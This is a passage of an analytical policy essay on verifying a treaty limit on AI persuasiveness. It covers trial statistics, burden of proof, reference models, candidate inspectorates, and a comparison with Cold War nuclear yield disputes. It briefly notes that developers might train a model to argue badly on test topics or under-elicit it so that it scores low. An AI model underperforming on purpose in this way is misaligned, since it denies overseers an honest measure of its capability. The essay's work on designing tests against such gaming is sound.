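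States should settle that compromise before testing their models, because a state that already knows its best model scores 16 will argue for a limit of 17. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, recommends fixing such a margin before seeing any data and tying it to a practical criterion. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, suggests that researchers who lack a practical criterion use the smallest effect they have the resources to detect. That is sensible for a psychology laboratory, but in a treaty it would make the limit laxer when the inspectorate had less money.

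### Writing the test

> (1) The outcome is a person's average agreement with three statements on a topic, each rated from 0 to 100 straight after a conversation.

Hackenburg and colleagues also averaged three ratings, which reduces the effect of one careless answer. Measuring opinions months later would be closer to what governments worry about but would make the limit almost untestable. In the June 2026 experiments, AI's effect shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9. If the example's numbers shrank in proportion, inspectors would have to distinguish an effect of 1.9 points from a limit of 2.2. By the formula given later, this test would need nearly 80,000 people per group instead of about 1,700. A treaty aimed at donations or votes would need a second outcome with its own limit.

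> (2) Testers shall compare people who talk to the model with people who talk to an AI about a neutral subject.

A neutral conversation is a less disputable control than a leaflet. Akbulut and colleagues compared their model with a control group that read one-sided cards, so the model's odds ratios depended partly on how many people the cards persuaded.

> (3) After a party submits a model, testers shall draw 40 contexts at random from an agreed list. Each context combines a country, one of its languages and a topic. Half of the participants in each context shall initially oppose the view the model argues for.

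Drawing the test topics late keeps a developer from training the model to argue badly on them. Akbulut and colleagues recommend testing in the high-stakes settings where people are likely to use a system, so the topic list should cover health and money as well as politics.

The rule about starting opinions is needed because people who already agree have less room to move. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points among those at the 75th. Without it, a state could make its model look weak by recruiting people who were already sympathetic.

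> (4) Testers shall receive the model without its safety training. They shall have three months and an agreed budget to make it as persuasive as they can, and shall then measure the strongest version's effect on new participants.

Google DeepMind tries to test its models with the extra tools and computing that real systems are likely to have, but it acknowledges that other actors may work much harder than testers to bring out a capability. Karnofsky would challenge professional persuaders to find the best way to use a model, as part of what he calls a "limit eval", the hardest test anyone could practically run. Testers could then clear a model with an easier test if it showed that the model lacked a skill needed to pass the hard one. No such test exists yet for persuasion, given how poorly the results of automated tests agree.

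New participants are necessary because the highest score from several attempts is partly luck. Suppose testers tried ten versions of the model, each with a true effect of 13 points, and ran a separate trial of each with 200 people per group. The highest of the ten scores would average about 16 points.

### Four ways to state the limit

The limit could be an absolute number or depend on how well someone or something else persuades. The table applies four versions of the limit to the same model. For the last version, the table assumes that 33% of people change their minds after talking to the model, compared with 20% in the control group, and that each conversation costs 10 cents.

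| Form of limit | The example model | How it ages | How a party could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed effect | Scores 13; the limit is 15 | Changes in meaning as the public becomes more or less receptive | Recruit people who are hard to move |
| Margin over human experts | Leads experts, who score 8, by 5; the limit is 7 | Slowly, until experts start working with AI | Insist on exceptional experts, or slow the model to human speed |
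| Margin over a frozen reference model | Leads the reference, which scores 8, by 5; the limit is 7 | Well for a few years, then badly as the reference goes out of date | Work harder on the reference's instructions than on the new model's |
| Cost per person persuaded | 77 cents; the minimum is 50 cents | Fast, because computing gets cheaper | Overstate costs, or pad the model's replies so that each conversation uses more computing |

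A fixed numerical limit is easy to understand, but a model's score depends on how easily people are persuaded when it is tested. If people learned to resist chatbots and every effect fell by a quarter, a model that once scored 17 would score under 13 and become legal without anyone changing it.

Human experts are a difficult baseline because the parties would have to agree on who counts as an expert. The lay people in the June 2026 experiments scored 4.7 points, so the example model would lead them by 8.3 and breach the limit of 7. It would lead the coached debaters, who scored 9.7, by only 3.3, which is within the limit. The choice of individuals within a group matters much less. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that persuaders of the same type differ with a standard deviation of only about 0.7 points.

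Experts are also expensive. Professional canvassers held 975 opinion conversations of about 14 minutes each, which at £140 an hour comes to roughly £32,000 before waiting time and prizes. A treaty body would need a similar panel of experts in every language it tested. Once experts routinely write with AI's help, their results will also partly reflect the AI's persuasive ability.

A frozen reference model is an old model that testers keep unchanged, with the same weights, software and instructions, and run beside the new model in every trial. If one trial's audience is harder to persuade and both models' effects fall by 2 points, the new model's lead over the reference stays the same. But if both effects fell by a quarter, a 5-point lead would shrink to 3.75 points. A limit on the ratio of the two effects would avoid this problem, but ratios become unreliable when the reference model's effect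 is small.

The baseline that models are compared with has to stay fixed. Ziosi and colleagues describe a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which total risk rises unnoticed because developers keep comparing their models with newer baselines. If a treaty let each model score 3 points more than the last, an 8-point model's successors could reach 17 points in three generations.

A frozen reference model has no training data on later events. Its arguments on new topics would therefore get worse every year, and new models' lead over it would grow even if they were not becoming more persuasive. Testers could reduce this problem by giving both models the same background documents. They would also need to keep their own copy of the reference model, because companies withdraw old commercial models.

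Cost per person persuaded is the hardest of the four to maintain. If computing prices halved, the example model would breach the limit because its cost would drop from 77 cents to about 38. The measure is also noisy, because a yes-or-no outcome carries less information than a rating. With 200 people per group, the plausible range is about 50 cents to $1.70.

The frozen reference looks like the best choice for a treaty that governments expect to last several years, and it can be combined with a fixed number:

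> (5) The limit is 15 points. Every trial shall include the reference model, which scored 8 points in the founding trial. The limit shall rise or fall with that model's score.

Since both models share a control group, this allows the tested model to exceed the reference by up to 7 points. The arithmetic below is the same for both versions, because each compares two groups of people.

### What a score of 13 or 17 would prove

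Suppose testers put 200 people in each group and individual changes of opinion have a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard error, or typical gap between a trial's result and the true effect, is √(2 × 20²/200) = 2 points. Testers can use a one-sided margin because only effects above the limit matter. At 95% confidence, this margin is 1.645 standard errors, or about 3.3 points.

A trial result of 13 would not prove compliance, because the true effect could plausibly be as high as 16.3. If by bad luck the trial measured 17, that would not prove a breach, because the true effect could be as low as 13.7. Proving compliance would require a score of 11.7 or less, and proving a breach would require 18.3 or more.

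Inspectors of physical goods face the same problem. OIML, the intergovernmental organisation for legal measurement, publishes a 2012 guide that uses the example of a law capping mercury in waste water at 10 nanograms per litre. When the uncertainty around a measurement extends past a limit, the interval alone can't decide whether the item conforms. Inspectors can still calculate a probability if they know how the errors behave. For errors that follow a bell curve, and with no other information about the model, it is

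probability of compliance = Φ((limit − measured score) ÷ standard error)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. A measured 13 gives Φ(1), or 84%, and a measured 17 gives 16%.

Whether 84% is good enough depends on who has the burden of proof and what they must prove. The table shows how often three models would pass a trial with 200 people per group.

| Rule | True effect 13 | True effect 15 | True effect 17 |
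|---|---|---|---|
| The developer must prove compliance (pass at 11.7 or below) | 26% | 5% | 0.4% |
| The best estimate decides (pass at 15 or below) | 84% | 50% | 16% |
| The accuser must prove a breach (pass below 18.3) | 99.6% | 95% | 74% |

If the developer must prove compliance, the compliant model fails about three trials in four, while if the accuser must prove a violation, a model 2 points over the limit passes about three in four. ISO/IEC (2012) calls the risk of accepting a bad item the consumer's risk and the risk of rejecting a good one the producer's risk. Moving the pass mark reduces one risk but increases the other, so reducing both requires a more precise trial.

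Existing rules place the burden of proof on different parties. In drug regulation, the maker of a copy has to show that it matches the original. The usual standard is that the 90% confidence interval for the ratio between the two drugs must lie within 0.80 to 1.25 (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026, *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*). In sport, the athlete gets the benefit of the doubt. Anti-doping laboratories apply decision limits that allow for measurement uncertainty, so an athlete whose sample is barely over a threshold does not fail (*Measurement uncertainty in anti-doping quantitative analysis for prohibited threshold substances*, 2012).

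A treaty could reasonably require a developer to prove compliance before releasing a model, but require a state that accuses another of a violation to prove the accusation. The developer knows its model better than anyone and can pay for a larger trial. In a dispute between states, a false finding could bring sanctions or wreck the agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union argued for years over this kind of accusation about nuclear tests.

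> (6) Before release, a party shall show with 95% confidence that the model is below the limit. A finding of breach requires 95% confidence that the model is above it. Any other result is inconclusive and requires a larger trial, which shall also count the earlier results.

The text needs to include the word "undecided" because even researchers often treat a lack of evidence for a difference as evidence that there is none. Lakens found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and nearly all of them relied on a result that was merely not statistically significant. Tomek and colleagues recommend separating effects too small to matter from effects the data leave unresolved.

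Counting the earlier results stops a party from discarding failures and retesting until its model passes. A model exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing any one trial, but a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten.

### How many people the test needs

The number of people needed in each group is

n = 2σ²(z₁ + z₂)² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of individual changes, and δ is the gap between the model's true effect and the limit. Setting z₁ = 1.645 keeps the risk of clearing a model exactly at the limit to 5%, and setting z₂ = 1.282 gives a 90% chance (90% power) of clearing a model δ points below the limit.

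For the example model, δ is 2 points, so n = 2 × 400 × 2.927² / 4, or about 1,700 people per group. A model with a true effect of 14 points has a gap of 1 point. Halving the gap quadruples the number of people required, so testing this model takes about 6,900 per group.

Lakens gives a similar formula for showing that two things are equivalent, which means ruling out a difference in either direction. With the same 1,700 people per group, that test would succeed only 80% of the time. A treaty would set no minimum for persuasiveness, so it needs only the half of the test that rules out a difference above the limit.

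A company that can afford to train a leading model can easily afford to pay the participants. At the £12 an hour that Hackenburg and colleagues paid, and allowing 20 minutes per person, two groups of 1,700 would cost about £14,000 and two groups of 6,900 about £55,000.

A small trial effectively lowers the limit when the developer has to prove compliance. With 200 people per group, a developer that wanted a 90% chance of passing would have to keep the model's true effect to about 9 points. With 1,700 per group, the effect could be as high as 13 points. Developers would therefore have a reason to pay for large trials. If the accuser had to prove a breach instead, developers would want the smallest trial that inspectors would accept.

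### Average or worst context

Now suppose the model's true effect varies between contexts instead of being fixed, with an average of 13 points and a standard deviation of 3. In a new context, the effect may differ from the average by about 6 points either way (1.96 × 3), however many people the testers recruit. The model would comply on average but exceed the 15-point limit in about a quarter of contexts.

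The 3-point figure is invented but plausible. Across the ten questions in the June 2026 experiments, AI's lead over human persuaders ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points. That range suggests a standard deviation of roughly 2 points, some of it sampling error. All ten questions were about British policy, so differences between countries and subjects could easily be larger.

If the limit applies to the average, adding contexts helps more than adding people, just as adding topics did. With k contexts and a total of N people per group, the standard error of the average is √(3²/k + 2 × 20²/N), which must be 0.68 or less for the example model to have a 90% chance of passing. With 19 contexts, no number of participants would be enough, and with 20, the trial would need about 47,000 people per group. The clause requires 40 contexts because the trial would then need about 3,300 people per group, or 83 in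 each context.

However, a model with an acceptable average could still be dangerous in a single language or on a single issue, and a government planning an influence campaign would use it where it worked best. Judging a model by the context where it is most persuasive would address this, but that rule would be far stricter than it sounds. Across 40 contexts, the example model's highest true effect would typically be about 19.5 points. To have a reasonable chance of staying under 15 points in every context, a model would need an average of around 8 or 9. Adding contexts would make the rule stricter still, since each one is another chance to exceed the limit.

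Sampling error inflates the highest score. Even if a model's true effect were exactly 13 points in all 40 contexts, its highest score with 83 people per group would typically be nearly 20 by chance alone. Testers should therefore repeat the highest-scoring context with new people before treating its score as a finding.

> (7) The limit applies to the average across all 40 contexts. If the model scores above 22 points in any one context, testers shall repeat the test in that context with 1,700 new people per group. It is also a breach if the repeat test shows, with 95% confidence, an effect above 22 points.

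The second limit has to be well above the first. If it were 20 points, the example model would have about a one-in-three chance of exceeding it in at least one of the 40 contexts. At 22 points, the chance would be about one in twenty. Governments that mainly feared narrow, targeted campaigns might choose the lower limit and accept more false alarms.

### Safety margins, alert thresholds and the review date

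A safety margin is the gap between the legal limit and the effect that governments consider dangerous. If they considered an effect of 18 points dangerous and thought testers might fail to elicit the last 3, they would set the limit at 15. The margin allows for weak elicitation, which a larger trial can't correct.

An alert threshold leaves a margin for progress between tests, and Google DeepMind may test more often or adjust its thresholds if progress speeds up. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful* recommends testing for abilities somewhat below the critical level as well as at it.

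Suppose inspectors test models every six months. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the version from seven months before, so an allowance of 3 points for progress between tests seems fair. The one-sided sampling margin for a trial of the size above is 1.1 points. Subtracting both from the 15-point limit gives an alert threshold of about 11. The example model, at 13, would exceed the threshold but not the limit, so its developer could keep it but would face more frequent tests.

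The parties would need to record which allowances they had already built into the 15 points. Otherwise, a cautious regulator might treat the alert threshold as the real limit and hold developers to 11 points, 7 points below the level anyone feared.

> (8) A model that scores above 11 points shall undergo a new trial every three months and after any further post-training. The parties shall review the contexts, the reference model and the limits every year. The limits shall remain in force until the parties agree to change them.

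*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) anticipates that capability thresholds will change through regular re-assessment, partly because society adapts as AI improves. Google DeepMind reviews its framework at least once a year. A company can change its own threshold after such a review, but states may fail to agree on a new one, so the treaty has to specify whether the old limit then lapses or stays in force. If it lapsed, a state whose next model was about to exceed the limit could block the renewal. If it stayed in force, a badly chosen number could become permanent because one party benefits from it. Keeping the old limit is probably better, since even an outdated limit restrains everyone while the talks continue.

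The reference model is the part of the rule most likely to need replacing. Testers could run the old and new references side by side for one round and adjust the permitted lead over the reference to keep the limit the same. If the old reference scored 8 points and the new one scored 10, the permitted lead would shrink from 7 points to 5 and the limit would stay at 15. Without that overlapping round, the parties could use each replacement to raise the limit without saying so.

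## Who would do the measuring

The draft rule gives its testers a lot of power. They decide how to make a model as persuasive as possible, find the participants and look after the reference model. If their result is two points too low, they could clear a model that breaches the limit. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) calls an evaluation independent when the evaluators can choose their methods, interpret the results and publish them without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers and model access. The evaluators must also be able to repeat their tests and keep testing over the years. Under a treaty, a rival state would also have to believe that the evaluators met these conditions.

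| Candidate | Access today | Persuasion testing so far | Who pays | A rival state's main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Complete | Google's trials with people, xAI's codeword game | The developer | It wants a low score |
| Commissioned outside testers | Whatever the client arranges | Checks of what Gemini 3 Pro will write, for Google | The client | They want the next contract |
| National AI security institutes | Voluntary agreements with some developers | The UK institute helped run large trials | Their own government | They serve that government |
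| EU AI Office | A legal right to demand it | It has sought a contractor for manipulation tests | The EU | It regulates other countries' companies |
| International network of institutes | Mainly models that anyone can download | None in its joint exercises | Its members | China is not a member |
| New international agency | None, because it does not exist | None | Presumably its member states | Large funders could put pressure on it |

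### Developers, hired testers and national institutes

Developers carry out many safety assessments themselves (UN News, 2026). According to King, Google DeepMind has released all the materials needed to repeat its trials with people, so a laboratory in another country could run the same trial on Google's public model. But clause (4) requires a test of the version without safety training, which that laboratory could not run. A developer that wanted a low score could also stop improving its prompts early, and nobody outside would know that better prompts could have raised the score.

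An outside firm has less reason than the developer to want a low score, but it may still favour the developer in order to be hired again. Participants in the Athens Roundtable discussion summarised by The Future Society wanted third-party audits of AI for children, under rules as strict as those for medicines. Medicine is an imperfect model, since drug companies pay for most trials of their own products. A treaty could instead have developers pay into a common fund and let the treaty body choose the firm.

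Among public bodies, the UK AI Security Institute probably has the most relevant experience, because its researchers worked on the June 2026 contest between AI and human experts. But the British and American institutes test unreleased models under voluntary agreements, which a company can end. Both institutes are also part of their governments. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses the US institute, wrote that the institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in international discussions of AI evaluation. This is normal for a government agency, but it gives Beijing an obvious reason to reject the institute's scores. A national institute may be tempted to treat its own country's companies more leniently than foreign ones.

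### What the EU AI Office can demand

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest legal powers of the six. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. For an evaluation, it can request access to the model, including its source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

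The Commission has also tried to buy tests for manipulation. In 2025 it offered contracts worth €9.08 million in six lots, one of them for harmful manipulation, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter's *AI Office Tender*. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice asks contractors to model the risk in workshops, propose thresholds and build evaluation tools that only the Commission can use. According to another copy of the notice, they may also have to run "uplift studies" on request, which compare what people can do with and without AI. Some of the Athens participants suggested such studies as the measure for a red line on manipulation.

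Winners of other lots have announced their work. FAR.AI, a research organisation, leads the work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. The consultancy Technopolis Group is working on sociotechnical risks. There seems to be no similar announcement for the manipulation lot, so it is unclear who is building that test or whether it works yet.

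Private tests are hard for a developer to prepare for, as are tests whose topics are chosen late. But if a treaty relied on private tests, other states would have to accept scores they couldn't check. The Office's powers also cover only models on the European market, not those that a government keeps for itself. The US government has often complained that EU digital rules burden American companies, and it might treat an unfavourable score as another trade barrier.

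### When several countries tested the same model

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is the closest existing body to a joint inspectorate. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. In December 2025, members agreed to drop "safety" from its name and focus on measurement, with the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The network has published three joint exercises. None covered persuasion, but they show how hard it is for different teams to get the same result.

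In the pilot, American, British and Singaporean institutes gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B a set of school maths problems. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reports that Singapore's first score was 89.9% and the US score was 96.4%, although both had shown the model the same eight worked examples. The teams exchanged code and output logs and traced the gap to limits on answer length and to how their software read the answers. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. Scores on a reading test ranged from 73.3 to 82.7 because the US team had put more work into its instructions to the model, a difference in elicitation that debugging could not remove.

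Maths problems have right answers, and a team can run them again after fixing a mistake. Mistakes in a persuasion trial are harder to fix. Testers can reanalyse the ratings, but they need new participants if their software cut the model's replies short. The network's suggestion that teams register their plans in advance would therefore be even more useful for persuasion trials.

The second exercise, reported in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), tested whether two downloadable models handled harmful requests safely in ten languages. One sample prompt asked for strategies to spread radicalising propaganda, but the exercise tested whether the model would help, not whether its propaganda would work. An AI judge disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones.

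Translation also changed what some questions tested. In Malay, a request to "forge" handwriting became a request to "copy" it, which sounds more innocent. Canada's institute used Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers by the laws and culture of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some prompts about copying protected works then made no sense, because T. S. Eliot's poems were out of copyright in Canada.

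The third exercise tested AI agents that use software tools. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports no consistent pattern in safety across languages. Each model had 156 tasks per language, so a gap of two percentage points was only about three tasks. Two AI judges disagreed with humans in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language. A limit on efficacy would avoid this problem because participants report their own opinions, but a limit on manipulative tactics would need a reliable judge in every language.

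According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office ran that exercise's hacking tests. They varied the instructions, tools and other settings, but the choice between two sets of hacking problems affected the results most. The nine automated persuasion tests also ranked the same models very differently, so agreeing on which test to use probably matters more than agreeing on how to run it.

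Adan and colleagues found that the lead institutes ran the models in every exercise, while no document shows that Kenya or Canada, which also took part, ran one. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring tools. The records may be incomplete, and Canada, at least, may have chosen its role. Still, a state whose experts only translated the questions would have to trust another state's score.

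The network is not moving towards trials with people. The title of its first guidance document limits its scope to automated evaluation of language models (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), *Best Practice*), and UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) names AI agents as the next priority.

### The UN panel and a new agency

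Unlike the network, the UN's scientific panel on AI has members from China and Russia. The General Assembly approved its 40 experts in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with China and Russia in favour and the United States and Paraguay against (Euronews, *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm*, 2026). Two of the experts are nonetheless American. All 40 serve in a personal capacity until February 2029 and, as Minkara explains, the panel must produce a report every year.

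The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can't act as an inspectorate, because it reviews evidence instead of testing models and its mandate is to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. In its preliminary report of July 2026, the panel (2026) warned that AI makes persuasive content easier to produce and target at scale. It described the institutions needed for independent assessments as "embryonic" and found that most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Its first full report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

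The panel could still review a test protocol and say whether the method was sound, but even that might be contentious. The Sociable reports that Maria Ressa, the panel's co-chair, told a press conference that the panel made no policy recommendations, then just afterward made her call to regulate the "machinery" of persuasion. A government that disliked a finding could use such remarks to question the panel's neutrality.

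A new agency could have a testing mandate from the start, staff from rival states and a duty to publish. But hiring people would take years, and the agency would need access to models whose owners currently have no obligation to provide it. If members paid according to the size of their economies, the United States and China would be both its largest funders and the states it inspected most.

### Problems particular to persuasion

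Ethics committees generally require informed consent and low risk, and they allow researchers to mislead participants only if they explain the deception afterwards. Google DeepMind's trials kept the stakes small and debriefed participants. Debriefing would be harder in a treaty trial. At 37 claims per conversation, as in the June 2026 contest, and a 30% inaccuracy rate, as in the most persuasive setup from 2025, a group of 3,300 people would read more than 36,000 inaccurate claims. Testers could not correct these by hand, so they would have to rely on software or a general warning.

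A committee in one country may also reject a topic, such as abortion or religion, that committees elsewhere approve. The testers must then either drop the topic everywhere or accept that the trials differ between countries. Dropping it everywhere would let any government with influence over its committees veto topics.

Some governments restrict political surveys. China has long required foreign organisations to run social surveys through licensed local firms and to get official approval first. Even in an approved survey, people may not answer honestly. If a third of participants always gave the politically safe answer, a true effect of 15 points would be measured as 10. Recruiting emigrants would avoid these restrictions but, as the Cantonese test showed, would change the audience.

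The treaty must also specify how to weight results from different countries. Suppose a model moves opinion by 11 points in a country of 50 million adults and by 17 in one of 500 million. The average is 14 if both countries count equally, which is under a 15-point limit, but about 16.5 if every adult counts equally, which is over it. If the larger country feared a campaign against its own citizens, it would want a separate result for its population instead of either average, but if that result were published, its rivals would learn which topics move its people most.

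The testers may be the biggest worry. Clause (4) gives them three months to make a model as persuasive as they can, which is the work a propaganda agency would want done. Each trial would also give them useful data. With 3,300 people talking to the new model and 3,300 to the reference model, they would collect 6,600 conversations with measured effects. Nine trials would produce more such conversations than Hackenburg and colleagues used to train their scorer in 2025.

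Deleting the conversations would reduce this risk, but rival states would then have nothing to check if they disputed a result. UK AISI reports that Canada's institute has argued that evaluators should be open about their methods while withholding dangerous details, such as data on weapons. The prompts that work best on voters are arguably dangerous details too, but another tester would need them to repeat the trial.

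### Two rivals and a neutral third

One workable arrangement would have an American institute, a Chinese one and a neutral third run the same trial in parallel. Singapore is a plausible third because it has led joint tests, though China might object that it belongs to a network with the United States. The procedure could have five steps:

1. Before they receive the model, the three teams publish a joint plan with the topics, the translated questions, the scoring code and the rules for excluding participants.
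2. Each team gets direct access to the model, on computers that the third institute controls, and tries separately to make it more persuasive. The third institute picks the strongest version in a small trial.
3. Each team tests that version on its own participants in all 40 contexts, with 3,300 people per group.
4. Each team lodges a sealed result before it sees the others'.
5. The middle result counts. If the highest and lowest are more than 1.6 points apart, the teams compare logs and repeat the trial.

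Adan and colleagues recommend direct access and a shared say over scoring, among other conditions, for joint testing. The second step uses the rivalry between the two sides, because the rival institute has a strong incentive to find the model's full strength. Using the middle result protects against one dishonest team. If the home institute reports 11 points, the third institute 13 and the rival 17, the result is 13, and it would stay 13 however much the rival exaggerated.

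The 1.6-point tolerance allows for sampling error. With 3,300 people per group and a standard deviation of 20 points, each team's result has a standard error of about 0.5 points when all three teams use the same contexts. If all three report honestly, their highest and lowest results would differ by more than 1.6 points only about one time in twenty. At £4 per participant, the three teams together would pay about £120,000 for participants in the new-model, reference-model and control groups.

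The arrangement depends heavily on the third institute. If either power can threaten its trade or funding, the middle result is no longer neutral. Three teams that use the same survey company could also agree closely and all be wrong. A model above the alert threshold would be under test almost continuously, because it needs a new trial every three months and preparing the strongest version alone takes three months. The arrangement covers only the models that states hand over.

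Sharing the work also spreads the skill it requires. Even if the third institute kept the prompts and conversations on its own computers and let visiting staff take away only the scores, those staff would still remember what had worked.

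## How earlier treaties handled limits that were hard to measure

The United States and the Soviet Union argued from the 1970s until 1990 about a numerical limit that neither could measure exactly on the other's territory. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed on 3 July 1974, prohibited underground nuclear weapon tests with a yield (the energy released) above 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

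The 150-kiloton limit was a political compromise. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the head of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Henry Kissinger then raised the figure to 150 after learning overnight that the defence secretary would accept nothing lower. Seismologists could have monitored any of the three limits.

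The treaty's limit also did not take effect for almost two years, and the United States used that time to test warheads with roughly two to seven times the permitted yield. A persuasion treaty with a similar delay would give developers time to finish models above the limit and collect conversations that help make later models more persuasive.

### How seismologists estimated the yield

An underground explosion sends out seismic waves, as an earthquake does. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report for the US Congress, explains how to get from the waves to a yield. Seismologists first calculate a magnitude, m, from the fast waves that travel through the Earth's interior:

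m = log₁₀(A/T) + B

A is the size of the largest wave in nanometres of ground movement, T is the length of one wave cycle in seconds, and B corrects for distance. They average the results from many stations and then find the yield, Y, in kilotons from a second equation:

m = a + b log₁₀ Y + site correction

The constants a and b come from explosions of known yield, mainly American tests in Nevada. The United States classified the values it used, so outsiders could not repeat the official calculation. Because the scale is logarithmic, a small error in the magnitude produces a large error in the yield.

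The site correction caused most of the trouble. The rock deep under Nevada is hot, perhaps partly molten, and absorbs much of the seismic energy. The rock under the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, is old and cold and transmits the waves well, so the same explosion looks bigger there. American scientists had seen this effect in 1965, when they set off an 80-kiloton explosion on an Alaskan island and the Nevada formula gave an estimate of 300 kilotons.

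Suppose a is 4.1, b is 0.75 and a Soviet test has a magnitude of 6.08. These numbers are illustrative, but the 0.35 correction is the one seismologist Lynn Sykes and colleagues used for Kazakhstan.

| Site correction | log₁₀ Y | Estimated yield |
|---|---|---|
| None | (6.08 − 4.1) ÷ 0.75 = 2.64 | 437 kilotons |
| 0.175 | (6.08 − 4.1 − 0.175) ÷ 0.75 = 2.41 | 255 kilotons |
| 0.35 | (6.08 − 4.1 − 0.35) ÷ 0.75 = 2.17 | 149 kilotons |

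The middle row resembles what the US government did. In 1977, according to van der Vink and Paine, its scientific advisers accepted that yield estimates for Soviet tests needed a correction but recommended one only about half as large as the data suggested. The advisers wanted to be fairly sure of not underestimating a Soviet test. In this example, the same caution makes a legal explosion appear to be 70% over the limit.

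Even with the right correction, the yield estimates had random errors. Officials described the uncertainty as a "factor of two", meaning that 95% of the estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Combining estimates from several types of seismic wave reduces the uncertainty. If each of Z independent methods has an uncertainty factor of K, their average has a factor of K^(1/√Z), so three methods with a factor of 2 give about 1.5. The Office of Technology Assessment thought a factor of 1.3 was achievable if the Soviets also calibrated their site by setting off explosions of known yield.

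Averaging yield estimates from different types of wave works because the waves all come from the same explosion and depend on its yield. The nine automated persuasion tests that ranked fifteen models so differently may not measure the same ability. If they don't, averaging their results would not give a better estimate of any one ability.

### The accusations and the scientific reply

Neither country ratified the treaty at first, but in 1976 each announced that it would observe the limit, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The US Air Force's monitoring centre soon began reporting Soviet tests well over 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviet government rejected the claims. The Reagan administration made the accusation public. In March 1987, it told Congress that a number of Soviet tests "constitute a likely violation" of the treaty.

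The Office of Technology Assessment disagreed. About 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had best estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method, but the same method put about as many American tests over it. If a country tests at exactly 150 kilotons, roughly half of its tests will appear to exceed the limit. Sykes and colleagues calculated that the six largest tests in Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986 averaged about 150 kilotons, with the highest at 161. Sykes had written in *The Yields of Soviet Strategic Weapons* (*Scientific American*, January 1987) that Soviet yields had been "generally overestimated".

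The accusers' strongest argument was that the largest explosions in Kazakhstan grew markedly about two years after the treaty was signed, which would suggest cheating if the earlier ones had already been at the limit. But the Soviets might have been testing below the limit at first, or might have moved their bigger tests to Kazakhstan from the Arctic. They also offered to let Americans calibrate the site. They would have had little reason to do so if they had cheated for a decade, because calibration would have corrected the estimates of past tests as well as future ones.

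Some officials misdescribed the uncertainty. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a test estimated at 150 kilotons might, "with 95 percent probability", have been as large as 300. But a 300-kiloton test had less than a 1 in 40 chance of appearing to be 150 or smaller, and the chance that three such tests would all appear that small was about 1 in 64,000. A 300-kiloton test was also just as likely to look like 600 as 150, so the Soviets could not have planned a series of illegal tests on the assumption that the estimates would be too low.

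Luck would help someone violating a persuasion limit more than someone violating a limit on nuclear explosions. Each illegal explosion gives the other side another chance to detect a violation, but a model has to pass its evaluation only once before its owner can use it in a billion conversations. This is another reason to require developers to prove compliance before release.

In June 1988, the director of the US arms control agency told Congress that the United States considered Soviet violations likely because it could not confirm compliance beyond reasonable doubt. Van der Vink and Paine point out that this reasoning almost treats uncertainty as evidence of guilt. A persuasion treaty could include an "inconclusive" verdict, as the draft rule does, but a president could still call an inconclusive result a likely violation.

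Van der Vink and Paine believe that opponents of a complete nuclear test ban exaggerated the measurement problem to delay one. Neither was neutral, since Gregory van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study and Christopher Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private group that had set up seismic stations near the Soviet test site. But they also quote Frank Gaffney, who had recently left a senior arms control post in Reagan's Defense Department. Gaffney wrote in 1988 that some officials welcomed long discussions of monitoring technology because they made it easier to delay a ban. A government that opposed a limit on AI persuasion could likewise delay it by repeatedly asking for a better test.

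### The joint experiment and the 1990 protocol

To make yield estimates more accurate, the original treaty's protocol required each side to share geological data and the yields of two calibration tests for each distinct testing area, but only after ratification. The US Senate withheld its consent to ratification partly because it doubted the yield estimates, so the two governments did not exchange the data until June 1988.

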